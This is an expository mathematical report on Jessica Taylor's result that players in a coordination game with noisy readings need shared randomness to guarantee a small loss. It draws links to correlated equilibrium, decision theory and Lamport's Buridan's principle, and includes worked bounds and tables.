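# Shared randomness and provable coordination in small cooperative games

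## Agents with one goal who must choose separately

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose too. Its best-known problems involve some conflict of interest, but common-payoff games have none. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define these as games in which, for any combination of actions, all the players get the same payoff, so their only task is to coordinate. In their example, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each picks left or right. Both get 1 if they pick the same side and 0 if they don't, so they can crash even though they want the same outcome.

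Players who share a goal but must choose separately can fail even when each of them reasons well. In July 2018 Jessica Taylor, in *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, described a game for two players who have the same goal but slightly different evidence. She proved that no way of choosing independently works well in every version of the game, but that the players can do well in all of them if they both see the same random number. The title refers to the donkey in a philosophical legend that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. An even smaller game is enough to explain most of the game theory terms used in her proofs.

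### The high/low game

Two players each choose high or low without seeing the other's choice. Both get the same payoff:

| | Partner chooses high | Partner chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses high** | 10 | 0 |
| **Player chooses low** | 0 | 5 |

A player's best response is the choice that earns that player the most, given what the others do. Choices form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so no player could earn more by switching alone. Both players choosing high is an equilibrium here, because if either switched alone, that player's payoff would drop from 10 to 0. Both choosing low is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would drop from 5 to 0.

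The game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomise. If a player's partner chooses high with probability p, the player's average payoff is 10p from choosing high and 5(1 − p) from choosing low. These are equal when p is 1/3, so if both players choose high with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing. They both choose high one time in nine, both choose low four times in nine, and choose differently the other four times. Their average payoff is 3⅓, which is less than the 5 each would get in the worse pure equilibrium, where both choose low.

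A cautious player can choose the same mixture for a different reason. Shoham and Leyton-Brown define a maxmin strategy as the one with the highest expected payoff in the worst case, where the other players do whatever hurts the player most. In the high/low game, that strategy is to choose high with probability 1/3, which yields 3⅓ on average whatever the partner does. If both players protect themselves this way, they reach the worst of the three equilibria, even though neither has a reason to harm the other.

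In a coordination game by Michael Bacharach, reproduced on the course page *What Is Team Reasoning?* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science), two people each click on A or B. They receive £100 each if both click on A, £1 each if both click on B, and nothing otherwise. Most people find the right choice in such games obvious, and more so as the gap between the payoffs widens. Yet both clicking on B is also an equilibrium. Colman and Gold (2017) argue in *Team reasoning* that orthodox game theory cannot explain why people pick the outcome that is best for everyone.

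Best-response reasoning needs a starting point. High is the best choice for a player who thinks the partner will choose high with probability above 1/3, but the partner's reason for choosing high is that they expect the same of the player. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, raises this difficulty about Nash equilibrium in general. Each player's part makes sense only if the others play theirs, and the others play theirs because they expect the first player to do the same. He remarks that many people will find this argument plainly circular. In the high/low game, the same reasoning supports low equally well.

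One proposed solution is for players to reason as a group instead of as individuals. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that people who identify with a group can rationally work out which joint outcome is best for the group and then do their part in it. This solves the high/low game, where one joint outcome is plainly best and both players know it. It doesn't help the two drivers choose a side, because left and right are equally good for the team. It also doesn't settle what team members should do when they disagree slightly about which outcome is best, as in Taylor's game.

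### Policies, losses and random numbers

Such a disagreement can arise if the payoff for both choosing low varies. Suppose this payoff, v, can be anything from 0 to 20, while the payoff for both choosing high is still 10. The players can plan together beforehand. They then separate, and each measures v, possibly with a slight error. Taylor's game has this form, with payoffs a tenth of the size.

A plan must now consist of policies. A policy is a rule that specifies a player's action, or the probability of each action, for each possible observation. For example, "choose low if the measurement is above 10, and high otherwise" is a policy. It is called a threshold rule because it switches actions at a fixed cut-off.

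The loss, which many authors call regret, is the best payoff attainable in a given case minus the policies' expected payoff in that case. If v is 16 and both players choose high, they get 10 when they could have had 16, so the loss is 6. A guarantee is a bound on the loss that holds in every case. If both players always choose high, the loss is zero when v is 10 or less and reaches its maximum of 10 when v is 20. The guarantee for this plan is therefore 10, which is poor.

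Someone with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible cases held before anything is observed, may accept a plan with a poor guarantee if its average loss is small. If every value of v between 0 and 20 is equally likely, always choosing high loses only 2.5 on average. Much of the argument over Taylor's result is about whether to judge a plan by its average or its guarantee. Her kind of guarantee also differs from that of a maxmin strategy, which guards against the partner, because her players trust each other completely and want protection against an unlucky value of v.

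Private randomness is a number that only one player sees and that is independent of the other players' numbers, as when each player rolls a die in a separate room. Shared randomness is a number that all the players see and that carries no information about the payoffs, as when they all watch the same die. In the original high/low game, where both choosing low pays 5, players who each toss a private coin to decide will choose differently half the time and average 3.75. With one shared coin, they always make the same choice and average 7.5.

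A plan to choose high earns 10 without a coin, so shared randomness has so far only prevented mismatches. It becomes interesting only when the players cannot fix the right joint action in advance.

### Correlated equilibrium

Game theorists had studied such signals long before 2018, mostly for games in which the players' interests conflict. Roth (2025), in *Correlated Equilibria*, explains them using the example of two drivers at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and a driver who stops gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −100.

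This game has two equilibria without randomness. In each, one driver always goes and the other always waits, so one of them never gets anything. If the drivers randomise privately, the equilibrium is for each to wait with probability 100/101. Each then expects a payoff of 0, because both nearly always wait, and there is still about a 0.01% chance of a crash. It would be far better for one driver to go half the time and the other to go the other half, but the drivers cannot achieve this by randomising privately. For example, if each independently goes with probability one half, both go a quarter of the time.

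A traffic light can coordinate drivers even if they aren't law-abiding. A driver who sees red knows that the other driver sees green and will go, so stopping is the best response. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going is best. This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions from which no player gains by deviating after learning their own recommended action. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which a player's recommendation carries no information about anyone else's.

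The condition rules out some attractive uses of a shared coin. Aumann gives a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets nothing. The players could average 3 each by using a coin to choose which of them defects. But the player chosen to cooperate can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too, so the arrangement fails the condition.

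In Aumann's general definition, the players need not all see the same signal. In his example, the game of chicken, each player gets 6 if both yield and nothing if both stand firm. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own move. If both follow it, each averages 5, compared with 4⅔ in the equilibrium where they randomize independently. A player told to yield has reason to obey because the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to stand firm, so yielding averages 4 and standing firm averages 3.5.

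The obedience condition is much less useful when players share a goal. In the high/low game, a device that always recommends low satisfies it, since nobody gains by being the only one to disobey. The game already has too many stable arrangements, and correlated equilibrium adds more.

### Three theories of how one agent should choose

An equilibrium is a property of all the agents' choices together, whereas a decision theory is a rule for how a single agent chooses. Three decision theories matter for what follows.

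Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent ranks acts by what they would cause, holding the other players' choices fixed. An agent that is confident its partner will choose low should therefore choose low, however much better it would be if both chose high.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs them, whether or not the act causes the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which two isolated players who think exactly alike face a prisoner's dilemma. Each can treat their own cooperation as strong evidence that the other will cooperate, which is a reason to cooperate under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

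Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent chooses as if it had not yet observed anything, doing what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formalizes version 1.1, in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best one, and only then looks up the output that mapping gives for the input it has received.

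### Three ways to miss the best outcome

Players who share a goal can fail to coordinate because they see slightly different evidence. Suppose both follow the threshold rule above and v is almost exactly 10. If one player measures 9.9 and chooses high while the other measures 10.1 and chooses low, they get nothing, even though both measurements were nearly right and the two options were worth about the same.

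Identical players have trouble when they must act differently. If the high/low game is changed to pay 10 only when one player chooses high and the other low, two copies of the same deterministic program that receive the same input will always make the same choice and earn nothing. Their similarity, which would help them in the original game, is an obstacle here. Labels that tell the copies apart can help, but only if the copies use them in compatible ways. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai noticed that the first version of UDT sometimes fails to coordinate, and he created version 1.1 to fix this.

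A group can also get stuck at a local optimum, a set of policies that no player can improve by changing only their own choice. Two players who have settled on low may both know that high would be better for both. They have the evidence they need, and they don't need to act differently from each other. But whoever switches first gets nothing, so an agent who follows CDT and expects the other to keep choosing low will do the same. Reaching the global optimum, the set of policies with the highest expected payoff, requires both to switch together.

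### Why such small problems

Taylor expects progress in decision theory to come from very simple problems, such as games with two players and two buttons. If every solution to a simple problem has a certain property, then any decision theory that solves the problem must allow for that property. One proof about a small game can therefore rule out a whole family of theories, including ones nobody has written down yet. A worked example of one successful strategy can't do this, because a quite different strategy might also succeed.

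In Taylor's game, players can keep their loss small for every value of the unknown payoff only if something beyond their separate observations links their choices. So a theory on which players always choose independently, given what each has seen, cannot guarantee a small loss in every case. Taylor concludes cautiously that something like shared randomness may be necessary for provably near-optimal play, even among players who want the same thing. She presents this as a constraint on the first step of a longer programme for formal decision theory, a step she considered unsolved when she wrote.

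The inference depends on the standard for what counts as a solution. Taylor requires the loss to be small in every case. Two players who trust a common prior and care only about their average payoff can, as she says, meet their own standard without random numbers, so her proof rules out nothing for them.

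## Why independent choices fail near a tie

Taylor's game is the high/low game with a variable payoff, scaled down by a factor of ten, and with X and Y in place of high and low:

| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses X** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player chooses Y** | 0 | u |

The value of u can be anything from 0 to 2. In *Buridan’s ass in coordination games*, the players agree on policies beforehand. Each then gets a reading of u drawn uniformly from between u − ε and u + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The two players' errors are independent. If ε is 0.1 and u is 1.3, for example, one player might read 1.22 and the other 1.37.

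The best attainable payoff is max(1, u), the larger of 1 and u. Players who saw u exactly could always get this by choosing X when u is below 1 and Y when it is above. Taylor gives a general argument about players who don't see u exactly. The numerical examples below are this report's own.

### The threshold rule at a tie

Suppose both players choose Y if their reading is above 1 and X otherwise. If u is more than ε away from 1, both readings fall on the same side of 1 as u, so the players match on the better option. They can fail to do so only when u is within ε of 1.

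The loss is largest near the middle of the band. When u is exactly 1, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, so the players both choose X a quarter of the time, both choose Y a quarter of the time, and choose differently the other half. Their expected payoff is 0.5 instead of a possible 1, a loss of 0.5. Better instruments narrow the band, but the loss at u = 1 stays the same as long as there is some error.

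A single player choosing between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of u, with the same faulty reading, could choose wrongly only when the two were nearly equal, and the expected loss would never exceed ε/8. Two players who shared one faulty reading would do just as well, because they would always match. So the large loss comes from the difference between the two players' readings, not from their inaccuracy.

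If the players default to X and choose Y only when a reading is clearly above 1, say above 1 + ε, they move the threshold but still mismatch near it. When u is exactly 1 + ε, half of all readings fall on each side of the new threshold, so the players again mismatch half the time. The loss there is slightly larger than before, at 0.575 if ε is 0.1, because when they mismatch they now forfeit an option worth more than 1.

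The players could instead each toss a private coin whenever their own reading falls within ε of 1. At u = 1 they would both toss coins and still mismatch half the time. The band of values in which they can mismatch would also be twice as wide. When u is 1 + ε, for example, the plain threshold rule loses nothing, but players with private coins choose differently three times in eight.

### The proof that no independent plan works

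Taylor's Claim 1 covers every repair of this kind. It states that for every pair of policies in which the players choose independently, given their readings, there is some u between 0 and 2 at which their expected payoff is at least 0.5 below max(1, u).

A policy gives a probability of choosing Y for each possible reading, which is always 0 or 1 under a threshold rule. The proof instead uses p(u), player 1's overall probability of choosing Y when the true payoff is u. This is the average of the policy's probabilities over the readings player 1 might get.

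The first step is to show that p is continuous, which means that a small enough change in u changes p(u) only slightly. This holds even if the policy jumps from X to Y at a single point, because the noise smooths out the jump. Suppose ε is 0.1 and u rises from 1.00 to 1.01. The range of possible readings shifts from 0.90–1.10 to 0.91–1.11, so the old and new ranges overlap by 95%. Even if the policy prescribes X for every reading that drops out and Y for every reading that comes in, p rises by only 0.05. In general, if u changes by d, p changes by at most d/(2ε). (Taylor uses a looser bound of d/ε, which also suffices.)

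The second step divides all possible plans into three cases, according to what player 1 does at the two ends of the range.

In the first case, p(0) is at least 0.5, so when u is 0, player 1 chooses Y at least half the time even though Y is worthless. The players earn something only if both choose X, which happens at most half the time. Their expected payoff is therefore at most 0.5, although they could have earned 1.

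In the second case, p(2) is at most 0.5, so player 1 chooses X at least half the time when u is 2. The players then earn at most 1 if player 1 chooses X and at most 2 if player 1 chooses Y. Their expected payoff is therefore at most 1.5, although they could earn 2.

The remaining plans are the sensible ones, in which player 1 usually chooses X when u is 0 and usually chooses Y when u is 2. Then p(0) is below 0.5 and p(2) is above it. Since p is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that p(u) is exactly 0.5 at some u between 0 and 2. At that value, player 1 in effect tosses a fair coin. Player 2 chooses independently, so their choices match half the time, whatever player 2 does. The players therefore get at most half of max(1, u), which means losing at least 0.5 because max(1, u) is never less than 1.

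This completes the proof. It doesn't depend on the size of ε, so a more accurate instrument doesn't improve the guarantee. It also places almost no restriction on player 2, who could use a completely different policy or even see u exactly. Giving one player a perfect instrument therefore wouldn't help if the other player's reading still contained some error.

The assumption of independence matters in the third case. If the players' choices were linked, for example by a shared random number, each player could still have a 50% chance of choosing Y at the critical value, but both could choose it on the same occasions.

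### How much better a plan could be

By Claim 1, every independent plan has a worst loss of at least 0.5. The threshold rule comes very close to 0.5, so the true minimum is not much higher. This calculation was done for this report and is not in Taylor's post.

We can write u as 1 + sε, where s runs from −1 to 1 across the band in which mismatches can occur. Each player then chooses Y with probability (1 + s)/2, so they choose differently with probability (1 − s²)/2, which is at most one half. When they match, it may be on the worse option, but the two options differ by at most ε within the band. The loss therefore can't be far above 0.5 if ε is small.

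For u ≥ 1, the exact loss is (1 − s²)/2 + εs(1 − s)(3 + s)/4. For small ε, its maximum is about 0.5 + 9ε²/32. The maximum for u < 1 is slightly lower. If ε is 0.1, the worst loss is about 0.503, at u ≈ 1.007. If ε is 0.01, the worst loss exceeds 0.5 by less than 0.00003.

So if the players care only about the guarantee, and not about their average under some prior, the simplest rule is almost as good as any independent plan. To do much better, they would need some way to link their choices.

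### The same failure without noise

Taylor remarks that noise isn't essential to the result. Her proof uses the noise only to show that p is continuous. If the players see u exactly but their policies are continuous functions of it, the intermediate value theorem still applies, and they lose at least 0.5 for some value of u.

Suppose the players see u exactly and each chooses Y with probability u/2, which rises from 0 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 2. At u = 1 they mismatch half the time and lose 0.5. At u = 4/3 each chooses Y with probability 2/3, and their expected payoff is about 0.70 instead of 1.33, a larger loss of about 0.63. A steeper policy would reduce the loss on either side of the tie. But if the probability of choosing Y still rises continuously from 0 to 1, it must equal one half at some u, where the players lose at least 0.5.

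Continuity is a restriction in this version of the game, because players who see u exactly and can switch abruptly at 1 lose nothing at any value of u. Noise imposes continuity on every policy, even an abrupt one. Without noise, the result matters only if something else prevents players from changing their behaviour suddenly in response to a tiny difference in u. One possible obstacle comes from physics and concerns the donkey in Taylor's title.

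### Lamport's principle

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) turns the story of the starving donkey into a mathematical argument. One bale of hay is at position 0 and another is at position 1, and the donkey starts at some point x between them. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there. If the donkey's position at a fixed deadline, such as the time it takes a donkey to starve, depends continuously on x, that position can't jump from 0 to 1 as x moves from one end to the other. So there is a range of starting points, possibly a very small one, from which the donkey reaches neither bale in time.

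The argument doesn't depend on how the donkey decides. Lamport concludes that no continuous mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time when its input can vary continuously. The mechanism will sometimes either take longer than the limit or end up between the permitted choices.

In Lamport's main modern example, a driver stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must decide whether to cross before the train arrives. When the train comes, a driver who reached the crossing long before it will be safely across, and one who gets there after it will still be on the near side. If the car's position at that moment depends continuously on when the driver reached the crossing, some arrival time in between leaves the car on the track. Lamport expects the driver in this case to hesitate, starting to cross, braking and then accelerating again.

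People who hear of the principle often propose that the driver stop when unsure. Lamport replies that the driver must then decide whether the case is unclear enough to stop, which is another discrete decision with a continuous input. The proposal fails because it creates a new borderline, as does the rule of defaulting to X in Taylor's game. Lamport mentions a similar mistake in his note on *Buridan's Principle*. A 2008 *New York Times* article proposed settling very close elections by a coin toss to avoid lawsuits over the exact count, but the lawsuits would then presumably be about whether the result was close enough for a toss. Lamport thinks the flaw is obvious to anyone who knows the principle, although he grants that vote counting isn't exactly an instance of it.

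Random vibration doesn't ensure that the donkey will eat either. If someone drops a ball at random onto a knife edge, tiny disturbances are as likely to keep it up as to push it over, even though they prevent anyone from balancing it there deliberately. In Lamport's view, the donkey may likewise starve by accident, although noise prevents anyone from starving it on purpose.

### A proof for electronic circuits

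A more careful version of the argument addresses an objection about devices that always settle eventually. A flip-flop, an electronic switch, comes to rest in one of two stable states, whatever state it starts from. Its final state is therefore not a continuous function of its starting state, which seems to contradict the assumption behind the principle.

Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, answer that continuity applies to the device's behaviour over any finite period, not to its final state. They consider a circuit that receives one pulse on each of two wires and must report which came first by sending a positive or negative pulse. Suppose the circuit takes longer and longer to respond as the two arrival times get closer. Its output over any fixed period, such as the first hour, then gets closer to a flat line, whichever pulse came first. The output can therefore change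 continuously from a positive pulse to a negative one by passing through a case in which the circuit never responds.

Lamport and Palais assume that the device's output varies continuously with its input, in the sense just described. They then show that one can move gradually from any possible input to any other, but not between the two kinds of output while keeping every response before a fixed deadline. It follows that, for any deadline, some inputs leave the device undecided when the deadline arrives. Adding noise hides which inputs these are but doesn't remove them, because they treat noise as one more input that nobody can predict.

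The assumption of continuity follows from standard theorems if reasonable ordinary differential equations describe the device. Lamport and Palais know of no general result for partial differential equations. Quantum mechanics also casts doubt on the assumption, because some measurements, such as an electron's spin, can yield only discrete values. Lamport examines a device that decides using an electron's spin and concludes that it fails too. Confining the electron closely enough to get an answer in time makes its speed uncertain, so it has some chance of passing between the two detectors. This is only one example, and he admits that he has no general argument.

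No experiment could prove the strict form of the principle, as Lamport acknowledges, because a circuit that hasn't decided within a week might still be guaranteed to decide within a year. He claims that in practice some decisions will occasionally take far longer than anyone expects. A test circuit designed to find the points of indecision can make a device that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. Lamport leaves open whether human indecision really kills people at railway crossings.

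### Indecision and mismatch

Taylor doesn't cite Lamport, but a commenter on her post expected her to mention his paper, and the two arguments are closely related. Both start with a range where one choice is clearly right at one end and the other choice is clearly right at the other end. Both then use continuity to find a point in between where the decision fails. In both, the choice itself hardly matters at that point.

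Lamport's failure, however, involves a single decision-maker who does not decide in time, whereas Taylor's involves two players who always act in time but may choose differently. She assumes that a player can compare a reading with a threshold, or consult a private coin, and then choose X or Y without delay. The probability of an action varies continuously in her game, while in Lamport's examples the physical state of the donkey or the car does. A coin toss would save a lone donkey that was sure to act on it, but two donkeys that could eat only if they chose the same bale would still go hungry half the time if they tossed separate coins.

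Lamport also discusses two people who walk towards each other and must pass on the left or the right. He treats this apparent coordination game as a single decision by the pair, since only their relative position matters. They can see each other and stop, so they won't collide, but they may take arbitrarily long to get past. Taylor's players can't see each other or stop, so any hesitation causes a mismatch.

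His closest example to her game is a computer processor. A device such as a disk sets a flag when it needs attention, and the processor checks the flag before each instruction. If the check comes while the flag is changing, the result may be a voltage halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1, which some circuits may read as 0 and others as 1. Dealing with the disk now or one instruction later makes little difference, but the processor can make errors if its parts act on different readings.

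Engineers deal with this by allowing more time. The probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short extra delay makes failure negligible. Delay doesn't have this effect in Taylor's game. Even if the players could use the extra time to take better readings, ε would shrink but not reach zero, and they would still lose at least half a unit at some value of u.

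Taylor's players can't compromise either, because they have no action halfway between X and Y. Lamport suggests that someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream should have half of each, which removes the need for a discrete choice. The closest each of Taylor's players can get to this alone is to choose at random, which causes the mismatch near a tie.

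## How a shared random number removes the failure

In Taylor's second result, Claim 2, both players see the same random number R after taking their readings. R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and carries no information about u. Taylor gives a pair of policies that use R and have an expected payoff of at least max(1, u) − 2√ε − ε for every u, so the loss shrinks towards zero as the readings improve. Under Claim 1, independent players lose at least 0.5 at some u however good their readings are.

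### One cut-off for both players

The policies in *Buridan’s ass in coordination games* use the function

f(v) = (v − (1 − √ε)) / (2√ε).

A player whose reading is v chooses Y if R is below f(v), and X otherwise. The function f rises linearly from 0 at v = 1 − √ε to 1 at v = 1 + √ε. A player with a reading below that range always chooses X, and one with a reading above it always chooses Y.

The rule is easier to understand after some rearranging. R is below f(v) exactly when v is above

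C = 1 − √ε + 2√ε·R.

C doesn't depend on either player's reading, so both players can compute the same value from R. It is uniformly distributed between 1 − √ε and 1 + √ε. The players are therefore following the earlier threshold rule with a single shared cut-off, except that the cut-off is now random.

Suppose ε is 0.01, so that C lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the players read 0.996 and 1.003. With a fixed cut-off at 1, they would choose differently. If R is 0.3, the cut-off is 0.96 and both choose Y. If R is 0.8, the cut-off is 1.06 and both choose X. They mismatch only if the cut-off falls between their readings, which requires R to be between 0.48 and 0.515 and has a 3.5% chance of happening.

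This doesn't contradict Claim 1, because any one cut-off still fails half the time when u equals that cut-off. But each value of u is bad for only a few of the possible cut-offs, so the expected loss is small at every u, provided that u doesn't depend on R. At the tie, each player still chooses Y half the time, but the two nearly always make the same choice. With ε at 0.01 and u at exactly 1, both choose Y 48.3% of the time, both choose X 48.3% of the time, and they differ 3.3% of the time.

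### The proof of Claim 2

The proof first bounds the probability that the players choose differently. This happens only if the cut-off falls between their readings. Both readings are within ε of u, so they are at most 2ε apart. The cut-off is drawn uniformly from a range of width 2√ε, so it falls between them with probability at most 2ε/(2√ε) = √ε.

It remains to check the payoff for each u.

If u is at least 1 + √ε + ε, every possible reading is at or above the top of the range of cut-offs, so both players choose Y and get u, which is the best they could do.

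If u is between 1 and 1 + √ε + ε, the players match with probability at least 1 − √ε, and any match is worth at least 1, so their expected payoff is at least 1 − √ε. The most they could have received is u, which is less than 1 + √ε + ε, so they lose at most 2√ε + ε.

If u is between 1 − √ε − ε and 1, the players could have received a payoff of 1. In this case a match is worth at least u, so their expected payoff is at least (1 − √ε)u. This is at least u − √ε, which is at least 1 − 2√ε − ε.

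If u is lower still, every reading is at or below the bottom of the range. Both players choose X and get 1, which is again the best they could do.

Taylor's proof has only two cases. She counts every match below 1 + √ε + ε as worth at least 1, but she overlooks the possibility that both players choose Y when u is slightly less than 1. The third case above covers this possibility, and her bound holds unchanged.

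Claim 2 needs weaker assumptions than Claim 1. Its proof uses only the fact that each reading is within ε of u. The errors needn't be uniform or independent of each other, and the bound would hold even if an adversary chose the errors without knowing R.

*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) uses the same device for algorithms that should give the same output when run on two different samples from one source. To estimate an average, the algorithm divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width and reports the midpoint of the interval that contains the sample's average. A shared random number sets where the intervals begin. Two runs give different answers only if a boundary falls between their averages. The probability of that is at most the gap between the averages divided by the interval width, which is the √ε bound in another setting.

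### The guarantee and the actual loss

With ε at 0.01 and u at 1, the fixed threshold rule has an expected payoff of 0.50. Claim 2 guarantees 1 − 0.2 − 0.01, or 0.79, for Taylor's policies. They do much better than this because the proof treats the readings as always 2ε apart. Two independent readings, each uniform over a range of width 2ε, differ on average by a third of that width, which is about 0.0067 here. The range of cut-offs is 0.2 wide, so the players mismatch with probability 0.0067/0.2, or about 0.033. Both options are worth 1 at the tie, so the expected payoff is about 0.967.

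These policies lose the most at u ≈ 1.052, slightly above the tie at u = 1, where the loss is about 0.047. The players mismatch about as often there as at the tie, and they also sometimes match on X when Y is better. Claim 2 guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.21, which is more than four times the largest actual loss.

The stated bound on the loss, 2√ε + ε, is useless when the readings are poor. It is below 0.5 only if ε is less than about 0.05. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.73, which is worse than what the fixed threshold rule achieves, although the actual worst loss of Taylor's policies is about 0.15.

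### How widely to spread the cut-offs

The players don't have to spread the cut-offs over a range of width 2√ε. They could use any range from 1 − w to 1 + w. A wider range makes the cut-off less likely to land between the two readings. But it also allows cut-offs farther from 1, which can lead both players to choose an option that is worse by a larger amount.

Both effects are easy to calculate for independent, uniform readings. The probability of a mismatch when u is well inside the range is ε/(3w), the average gap divided by the width. The other cost is greatest when u is about halfway between 1 and the edge of the range. The better option there is worth w/2 more than the worse one, and about a quarter of the cut-offs lead both players to choose the worse one, so the cost is about w/8. The worst loss is therefore roughly ε/(3w) + w/8. Exact values for ε = 0.01, worked out here, are as follows:

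| Range of cut-offs | Chance of a mismatch at u = 1 | Worst loss at any u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 6.7% | 0.074 |
| 0.90 to 1.10 (Taylor's choice) | 3.3% | 0.047 |
| 0.84 to 1.16 | 2.1% | 0.042 |
| 0.70 to 1.30 | 1.1% | 0.049 |
| 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.7% | 0.070 |
| 0.00 to 2.00 | 0.3% | 0.129 |

With the widest range, the players almost never mismatch, but their worst loss is nearly three times what it is with Taylor's range. The best range is slightly wider than Taylor's, with w at about 1.63√ε, and lowers the worst loss only from about 0.46√ε to about 0.41√ε. With either of these two ranges, halving the worst loss requires readings four times as accurate.

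### Why the loss can't shrink faster than √ε

No plan for using the shared number can make the loss shrink in proportion to ε when the readings have independent, uniform errors, although the loss does shrink that way for a single player with one faulty reading. Taylor doesn't discuss this, and the argument below was worked out for this report.

Suppose a plan keeps the expected loss at or below L for every u. The plan may use any kind of shared random number, and private ones as well. Once the shared number is fixed at r, only u links the players' choices, so the reasoning behind Claim 1 applies for that r. Let p(u) be player 1's probability of choosing Y when the payoff is u and the shared number is r.

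For at least half the values of r, weighted by their probability, player 1 must switch from X to Y close to u = 1. When u is 1 − 8L, choosing Y loses at least 8L, because the players can then get at most 1 − 8L. The expected loss is at most L, so p, the probability that player 1 chooses Y, is at most 1/8 when averaged over r. Therefore p is one half or more for at most a quarter of the values of r. Similarly, choosing X loses at least 8L when u is 1 + 8L, so p is one half or less there for at most a quarter of the values. For the remaining values, which make up at least half, p is below one half at 1 − 8L and above it at 1 + 8L. Since p is continuous in u, it must equal one half somewhere between.

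Each such crossing guarantees a minimum amount of mismatching. A player who chooses Y with probability p mismatches an independent partner with probability at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, whatever the partner does. At the crossing, this minimum is 1/2. When u moves a distance d from the crossing, p changes by at most d/(2ε), so the mismatch probability is at least 1/2 − d/(2ε). Plotted against u, this lower bound forms a triangle with height 1/2 and base 2ε, so its area is ε/2.

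At least half the values of r contribute a triangle, so the graph of the overall mismatch probability has an area of at least ε/4. All of that area lies between 1 − 8L − ε and 1 + 8L + ε, a stretch of width 16L + 2ε. (If this stretch extended beyond the permitted values of u, L would already be above (1 − ε)/8, which is far larger than √ε/8 when ε is small.) A mismatch always costs at least 1, so the graph can never be higher than L. Therefore

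L(16L + 2ε) ≥ ε/4,

and for small ε this means that L is at least about √ε/8.

If ε is 0.01, every plan has a worst loss of at least about 0.012, and the best range of cut-offs in the table has a worst loss of 0.042. The argument shows that the smallest possible worst loss is of order √ε, but not where it lies between these figures. The players can dilute their mismatches only by spreading their switches over a wide range, and the range can't be much wider than the loss they are willing to accept.

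Impagliazzo and colleagues prove a lower bound in much the same way. Their algorithm sees m tosses of a coin and must decide whether the probability of heads is 1/2 − τ or 1/2 + τ. For some fixed value of the shared random string, the algorithm's probability of giving one of the two answers passes through 1/2 at some intermediate coin. That probability stays between 1/3 and 2/3 over a range of coins with width of order 1/√m, and for every coin in this range, two runs disagree with probability greater than 4/9. For a coin picked at random between the two extremes, the chance of disagreement is therefore at least of order 1/(τ√m), which is the noise divided by the distance between the extremes.

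In their problem the range is given in advance. Taylor's players can choose a wider range, but they then have to choose the worse option more often. The square root comes from balancing the benefit of a wider range against the loss from choosing the worse option.

### How many random bits the players need

R is a real number with infinitely many digits, but the players need very few of them. To count the bits they need, we can start with a single coin that both players watch.

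Suppose heads sets the cut-off at 1 − ε and tails sets it at 1 + ε. The coin then decides for any player whose reading is within ε of 1, with heads meaning Y, and other players follow their readings. Unlike the earlier plan with private coins, this plan never fails at u = 1, because both readings are then within ε of 1 and both players use the same toss.

With the coin, mismatches happen at the edges of the band instead. When u is 1 + ε, half of all readings are inside the band. If the coin shows heads, players inside the band and above it all choose Y, so they match. If it shows tails, players inside the band choose X and those above it choose Y, so the two mismatch half the time. Overall they mismatch a quarter of the time, and their worst loss is about 1/4, half of what it was without the coin.

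With k coin tosses, or bits, the players can choose among 2^k equally likely cut-offs. Suppose these are spaced 2ε apart and centred on 1. Both readings lie in an interval of width 2ε, so at most one of the cut-offs can separate them. The tosses select that cut-off with probability 2^−k, and even then the players mismatch at most half the time. The probability of a mismatch is therefore at most 2^−(k+1), and each further bit halves this bound.

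Each further bit also doubles the range of cut-offs, which now extends about 2^k·ε on either side of 1. By the earlier estimate of w/8, choosing the worse option then costs up to about 2^k·ε/8. The worst loss is roughly

2^−(k+1) + 2^k·ε/8.

For ε = 0.01, an exact calculation gives:

| Shared bits | Possible cut-offs | Worst loss at any u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.131 |
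| 3 | 8 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.057 |

Four coin tosses are nearly as good as Taylor's continuous random number, which gives a worst loss of 0.047. A fifth toss makes the worst loss slightly larger because the cut-offs extend too far from 1. Players with a fifth toss would do better to keep the range used for four tosses and place the cut-offs closer together.

The two parts of the estimate are equal when k is 1 + ½·log₂(1/ε) bits, and the worst loss is then about √ε/2. For example, players whose readings are accurate to one part in a million can keep their loss to about 0.0005 with 11 coin tosses.

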